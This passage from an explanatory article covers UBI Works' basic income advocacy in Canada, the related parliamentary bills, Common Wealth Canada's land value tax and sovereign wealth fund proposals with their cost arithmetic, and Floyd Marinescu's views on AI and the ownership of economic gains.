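| Average change for the poorest fifth of households | +$6,179 | +$6,069 |
| Average change for the middle fifth | −$1,358 | −$1,448 |

The Budget Officer assumed that governments would cover the cost by abolishing tax credits for people on low incomes and reducing the amount that everyone can earn tax-free. The only remaining cost, $3.6 billion to $5 billion, would come from people working less. But middle-income households would lose money on average, and the richest fifth would lose a smaller share of their income than the next-richest fifth. CANCEA assumed that the richest would pay most, which explains much of the difference in who gains. It also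 counted a boost from extra spending that the Budget Officer left out.

UBI Works accepts the Budget Officer's work selectively. Its *Factsheet 2025* (2025) gives the fall in working time as 1 per cent, or "basically a few hours a year". For someone who works 1,800 hours a year, the estimated fall would be 20 to 25 hours. The Budget Officer expects the largest effect among low-wage workers, some of whom would leave work altogether. The estimated effect is still small, and much closer to UBI Works' view than to that of critics who expect large numbers of people to stop working.

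The factsheet also says that a basic income "could virtually eliminate poverty", but it cites the Budget Officer's estimate that poverty would fall by 40 per cent under the official measure. It gives a figure of 80 per cent for a different, lower poverty line. The larger payments that CANCEA modelled would reduce poverty further but cost more.

UBI Works has welcomed, on its social media profile, an estimate by two economists that a scheme could cut poverty in half for half the previously expected cost. The Budget Officer reached its own halved cost estimate by counting relatives' incomes together. In the study that UBI Works funded, Findlay and colleagues recommended tying payments to individuals instead, so that women and others would have more choice about whom they live with. That would give up the savings from counting relatives' incomes together, so a campaign has to choose between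 lower cost and greater independence for recipients.

### Petitions, party votes and bills

UBI Works' online petitions have generated more than 800,000 emails to officials since 2019, according to the University of Waterloo, though one supporter may have sent several. UBI Works claimed 40,000 supporters in 2020 and more than 150,000 later.

Delegates at the Liberal Party's 2021 convention voted overwhelmingly for a basic income. The university says the delegates used references from research that UBI Works had promoted, which is the most specific evidence of UBI Works' influence. But the pandemic had already made the idea popular. Nearly nine million people had received the emergency benefit, and the polling firm Angus Reid found in 2020 that 59 per cent of Canadians supported a basic income. The Liberal government's April 2021 budget did not mention a basic income.

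In 2023 the party adopted basic income as official policy and made it a priority. By then Senator Kim Pate was sponsoring Bill S-233 in the Senate, Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party was sponsoring Bill C-223 in the House of Commons, and more than 32,000 people had signed in support of the bills. Both bills would have required the finance minister to develop a framework for a "guaranteed livable basic income" for everyone over 17, but they would not have authorized any payments.

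The House defeated C-223 on 25 September 2024, according to openparliament.ca's *National Framework for a Guaranteed Livable Basic Income Act*. The governing Liberals had adopted basic income as party policy the year before. The Senate's finance committee studied S-233, but the bill lapsed when that Parliament ended.

Pate introduced a successor, *Bill S-206*, in the Senate on 28 May 2025. Senators sent it to the same committee on 6 November, and it was still there in August 2026. A new House bill, C-253, had its first reading in October 2025, but the Parliament of Canada lists it as "outside the order of precedence", meaning it is not yet in line for debate.

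UBI Works has lobbied for the Senate bill, and other groups use its tools. In August 2026, Canadian Muslim Journal's *Strengthening the Safety Net* sent readers to the UBI Works website to write to senators and members of Parliament. The bills also had support that UBI Works did not create. The National Inquiry into Missing and Murdered Indigenous Women and Girls called for a guaranteed livable income in 2019, before UBI Works ran its first petition, and Senator Kim Pate still cites that call. In *Wealth Tax*, a statement of 3 November 2026, her office said that calls for a basic income were "not reflected in current federal areas of focus".

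## Common Wealth Canada, views on AI, and present role

UBI Works and its allies in Parliament campaigned for a guaranteed basic income as a remedy for poverty. By January 2023, Marinescu was also arguing for paying people on the grounds that everyone has a claim to a share of the value of the country's land and natural resources. He and the UBI Works team set up a separate project, Common Wealth Canada, to promote this idea.

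Marinescu explained the separation in an open letter, *An introduction to Common Wealth for Basic Income Supporters*. Friends lobbying for basic income in Parliament had warned the team that talk of dividends for everyone could confuse the case for relieving poverty and endanger the progress made. He wrote that basic income in Canada had come to mean the guaranteed form. He thought the country could have both a guaranteed income and a dividend, as it does for older people, with the Guaranteed Income Supplement for those with low incomes and Old Age Security in recognition of their years in the Canadian economy.

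So UBI Works, despite its name, kept advocating a guaranteed payment, while advocacy for a universal one moved to a project whose website said little about basic income. Marinescu also wrote in the letter that he had "founded and funded" UBI Works, which partly answers who pays for it, though he gave no amount.

### Economic rent and land value tax

Economic rent is income from owning something scarce, such as land, beyond what it takes to keep it in use. Suppose two identical houses each cost $400,000 to build. One stands on a $100,000 plot in a small town, the other on a $600,000 plot beside a city subway station. The second owner can charge a tenant far more. The extra income comes from the subway, the jobs nearby and the number of people who want to live there. The plot would still exist if its owner earned less from it, so this income is economic rent.

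A land value tax is a yearly tax on the value of a plot of land, excluding the house on it. At 1 per cent, the two owners would pay $1,000 and $6,000. An ordinary property tax at the same rate would cost them $5,000 and $10,000. A $100,000 extension would add $1,000 to either owner's property tax bill but nothing to their land value tax.

Thomas Paine proposed a citizens' dividend from land rent in 1797, and the American writer Henry George argued for taxing land in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). Their modern followers add that a land tax is more efficient than taxes on wages or buildings, which can discourage work or construction, because landowners cannot respond by producing less land.

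### The $421 billion estimate

Marinescu wrote the project's main paper, *Natural Common Wealth and Economic Rent in Canada* (2023), with his UBI Works colleagues Ben Earle, Liam Wilkinson and Ken Yang. They estimated economic rents at $421 billion a year and thought governments could collect $241 billion of this on top of what they already took.

| Source of rent | Total per year | Already collected | Could also be collected |
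|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $320 billion | $47.7 billion | $194 billion |
| Oil and gas | $50.4 billion | $14.6 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Carbon emissions | $38.8 billion | $5.9 billion | $32.9 billion |
| Minerals | $7.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Forestry | $3.2 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Fisheries | $1 billion | $0.04 billion | $0 |
| All | $421 billion | $72 billion | $241 billion |

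Land makes up most of the total. Nobody measures its rent directly, so the paper multiplies Statistics Canada's figure for the value of land, $5.824 trillion, by 5.5 per cent, the long-term average ratio of a property's yearly net income to its price. That ratio has ranged from 3 to 8 per cent, which would put land rent between $175 billion and $466 billion.

They proposed collecting three-quarters of land rent, or $242 billion. Existing property taxes already take $47.7 billion from land, which leaves $194 billion. The tax rate would have to be about 17 per cent, because the tax lowers the price it applies to:

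price of land = yearly rent ÷ (tax rate + 5.5%)

The $600,000 plot by the subway yields $33,000 a year at 5.5 per cent. If the government takes three-quarters, or $24,750, the owner keeps $8,250. A buyer who wants a 5.5 per cent return will then pay only $150,000 for the plot, and $24,750 is 16.5 per cent of that price. The authors calculated that land prices across the country would fall by 76 per cent.

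The dividend is a simple division:

$241 billion ÷ 31.6 million adults = about $7,600 a year

The exact figure in the paper is $7,622. A footnote gives a 2021 adult population of 30.99 million, which would make the dividend $7,776, so the authors probably divided by the larger population of 2022, the year they simulated. The dividend from land alone would be $6,136, close to the $6,000 universal payment in UBI Works' 2020 recovery plan. The full dividend is about a third of what the Parliamentary Budget Officer's guaranteed income scheme would pay a single person with no income.

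The January letter, written when the paper was a draft, mentioned possible payments of up to $16,000 a year. Paying that amount to 31 million adults would cost $496 billion a year, more than the total rent in the final estimate.

### A quarter of Canada's output?

On their summary page, Earle and colleagues write that these rents equal "roughly 1/4 of Canada's entire economic output". By their own figures, the share is about 16 per cent, since the rents are $421 billion and national income was $2.698 trillion in 2021.

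The claim may come from a different estimate of land rent. The authors also considered British and American calculations that put land rent at about 22 per cent of national income, or $593 billion for Canada. Adding the other rents in the table brings the total to $694 billion, or 26 per cent. But they based the paper's $241 billion figure on the lower estimate of land rent.

The paper's conclusion contains a similar slip. It presents the rent that could be collected as more than all the income tax Canadian governments raise, but the summary of findings puts it at 83 per cent of personal income tax.

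### Objections to the tax

The fall in land prices would hurt people who have already bought. Someone who paid $1 million for the house by the subway, with an $800,000 mortgage, would own a property worth $550,000. In *The Brief Case for Land Value Tax in Canada*, Wilkinson acknowledges that the assets behind many mortgages would "lose substantial value" under a tax on this scale, and recommends introducing it slowly. That would spread out the payments but protect prices less than it seems to. Buyers pay for the income they expect from land, so prices would begin to fall as soon as buyers believed the tax was coming.

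Some owners have valuable land but little cash. Wilkinson's example is an elderly woman with a large plot and a small income, who could defer the tax until the property is sold. Deferral works at a low tax rate, but at the rate in the paper, the owner by the subway would owe more than the plot was worth after about six years, and more than the house and plot together after 22, even without interest. Wilkinson also suggests rebates and cuts in other taxes for poorer households, which would help more.

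Tenants may worry that landlords would pass the tax on to them, a question UBI Works lists in the project's public FAQ. The standard answer is that landlords already charge what tenants are willing to pay, and that the tax does not reduce the supply of land. A harder question on the list is what would happen to cities' property taxes if land prices fell by three-quarters. Cities would lose much of their tax base and would have to raise rates or get a share of the new revenue.

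In *Land value tax can fix the incentives plaguing our housing market*, Common Wealth Canada says the tax could make the median home 42 per cent cheaper, but this refers to the purchase price. A new buyer of the house by the subway would pay $450,000 less for the land but owe $24,750 a year in tax, which equals the interest on $450,000 at 5.5 per cent. Common Wealth Canada acknowledges that homeowners' stream of payments would be "unchanged". Buyers would need smaller loans, and the tax could encourage owners of vacant or underused plots to build. But whether a household gained financially would depend largely on how the government used the revenue.

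Common Wealth Canada's case for economic growth also depends on that choice. It relies on *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, in which Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues modelled a shift in US taxes onto land. Common Wealth Canada says that raising the land tax rate by five percentage points while cutting taxes on work and capital could enlarge the economy by 15 per cent. A government that paid out the revenue as dividends could not use the same money to cut those taxes. Cutting them might also make it harder to lower housing prices. The 2023 paper cites a British simulation in which a 2.4 per cent land tax, used to reduce other taxes, raised land prices by more than 40 per cent.

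Other critics doubt that the tax would work in practice. Conversable Economist's *The Impracticality of Henry George's Land Tax* (2025) reports that when Britain taxed land before the First World War, builders struggled to get funding and construction fell. Britain abolished the taxes in 1922. The post quotes the writer Watling, who calls a pure land value tax "chimerical" because countries that raise large sums from land do it through property taxes. In Move Smartly's *Reviving an Old Idea to Solve Modern Housing Challenges*, a Toronto housing analyst who interviewed Marinescu also saw practical shortcomings.

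Wilkinson replies that Estonia taxes only the land and that British Columbia already values land and buildings separately every year. Common Wealth Canada adds that construction rose in Pennsylvania after taxes shifted from buildings to land. These examples make a modest land tax look workable. They provide much less evidence about a national tax that takes three-quarters of land rent, and Wilkinson treats changing the mix of property taxes as the more moderate option.

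Common Wealth Canada now uses "land value return" on its home page to cover both taxes and other ways of recovering land value that public investment creates.

### The $2 trillion fund

The project's second proposal is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. *Canada's Sovereign Wealth Fund* by Yang and Marinescu (updated 3 November 2026) proposes one with $2 trillion in assets. Every adult would hold one share, which they could not sell or leave to heirs. An independent board would manage the fund, and governments could not spend the principal.

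They estimate that it could pay out $60 billion to $90 billion a year, which is half of a 6 to 9 per cent return, with the other half reinvested. They put the dividend at up to $2,600 a year for each adult, or about $217 a month. At the lower return, it would be closer to $1,700 a year. Either amount would be a useful supplement but far too little to live on.

It is much less clear how Canada would accumulate $2 trillion. Yang and Marinescu list many possible sources, including resource royalties, shares in large companies, levies on AI, borrowing and newly created money, without saying how much each would contribute. One scenario in the 2023 paper put $47 billion a year from resources and carbon into a permanent fund. If governments contributed that much every year and reinvested all the returns, the fund would reach $2 trillion in about 22 years at a 6 per cent return, or 18 years at 9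 per cent. If the fund paid out half its returns from the start, it would take about 28 years at 6 per cent, or 24 at 9 per cent.

Alberta's experience shows how hard it is to keep saving. The province started a fund in 1976, stopped depositing resource revenue a decade later and spent nearly all the earnings. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, estimated that the fund would have held $243 billion in 2023, instead of $16 billion, if Alberta had followed Alaska's rules. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and Yang and Marinescu argue that the payments give voters a reason to protect the fund.

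In April 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the Canada Strong Fund, a national fund with an initial $25 billion, as Global News reported. It is meant to invest in Canadian projects alongside private companies. Yang and Marinescu welcomed it as a first step, though it is one-eightieth of the size they propose.

Policy Options (2026) doubted that Canada needed even this fund. It argued that most such funds store a resource windfall or manage persistent export surpluses, and that neither concern is particularly relevant to Canada. It also objected to borrowing the money abroad. A fund built on debt leaves the public better off only if it earns more than the interest. Yang and Marinescu acknowledge a further problem for Ottawa, which is that most resource revenue belongs to the provinces. They suggest separate provincial and federal funds under one administration, which would need the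 provinces' consent.

### From lost jobs to ownership: Marinescu on AI

In the 2018 letter he co-wrote, Marinescu treated AI mainly as a threat to job quality. Software Engineering Daily's podcast interview *Basic Income with Floyd Marinescu* (December 2019) still started from automation. According to the programme's introduction, automation also creates jobs, and the net effect was unclear.

He then shifted his emphasis towards who owns the technology. In an interview for the Henry George School of Social Science, he linked worker displacement to the private capture of common resources and described economic rent as humanity's "technological inheritance". In the January 2023 letter, he asked how everyone could share in progress when income increasingly went to property owners.

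The 2023 paper warned that AI could concentrate wealth "at a societal scale" but did not estimate the rents involved. It cited the Windfall Clause, a commitment by AI companies to give away part of any unprecedented profits, and said some leading firms had adopted it, without naming any.

The November 2026 proposal goes furthest. Yang and Marinescu expect AI to send a growing share of income to people who own assets, and they present the fund as a way to make every citizen an owner. They forecast that labour's share of income "risks stagnating or declining", a more modest claim than the heading "AI Dividends in the Post-Labour Economy" suggests. Their argument doesn't depend on mass unemployment, because people could keep their jobs and still fall behind asset owners.

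They cite the economist Matt Rognlie's finding that housing accounts for nearly all of the income that has shifted from labour to capital. This supports taxing land, but it also suggests that technology was not the main direct cause of that shift. If AI companies take most of the future gains, a Canadian land tax would miss much of them, and a fund that owned shares around the world would capture more.

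Figures from 2026 give some support to Marinescu's earlier concern about jobs. Basic Income Earth Network's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) reports that US employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May and cited AI for 38,579 of them, about 40 per cent. The attributions to AI are the employers' own, and the figures don't count new hiring.

His later argument depends more on whether income shifts from workers to owners. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats a larger share of income going to capital as one of several possible outcomes and calls the size and timing of AI's effects "highly uncertain".

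### Present role and Progress.org

According to his undated biography at Common Wealth Canada, Marinescu is chief executive of C4Media and has invested in more than a dozen start-ups. In 2026 his contributor page at Progress.org described him as the founder of Common Wealth Canada and UBI Works.

Progress.org publishes essays on sharing the value of land and natural resources. Marinescu took it over from a previous owner by May 2026 at the latest. The publication launched in its present form that month, with Marinescu and Martin Adams as editors, although the site is much older. It is free to read and asks supporters for $8 a month.

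Marinescu's first essay there in 2026, published in May, explains the difference between a guaranteed and a universal basic income. The second, *The 18-Year Pattern Predicting 2027's Market Crash* (2026), followed on 5 June. According to the site's machine-written wiki, he argues that land prices typically rise for 14 years and fall for four, and expects the next crash in 2027.

The dates he reportedly cites are weak evidence for that forecast. Chicago's land prices peaked in 1836, 1856, 1872, 1890 and 1925, with gaps of 20, 16, 18 and 35 years. The last gap is almost twice as long as the theory predicts. *Will the Housing Market Crash in 2026?* (Jacobson, 2026), which Progress.org has republished, also assesses the evidence for the cycle.
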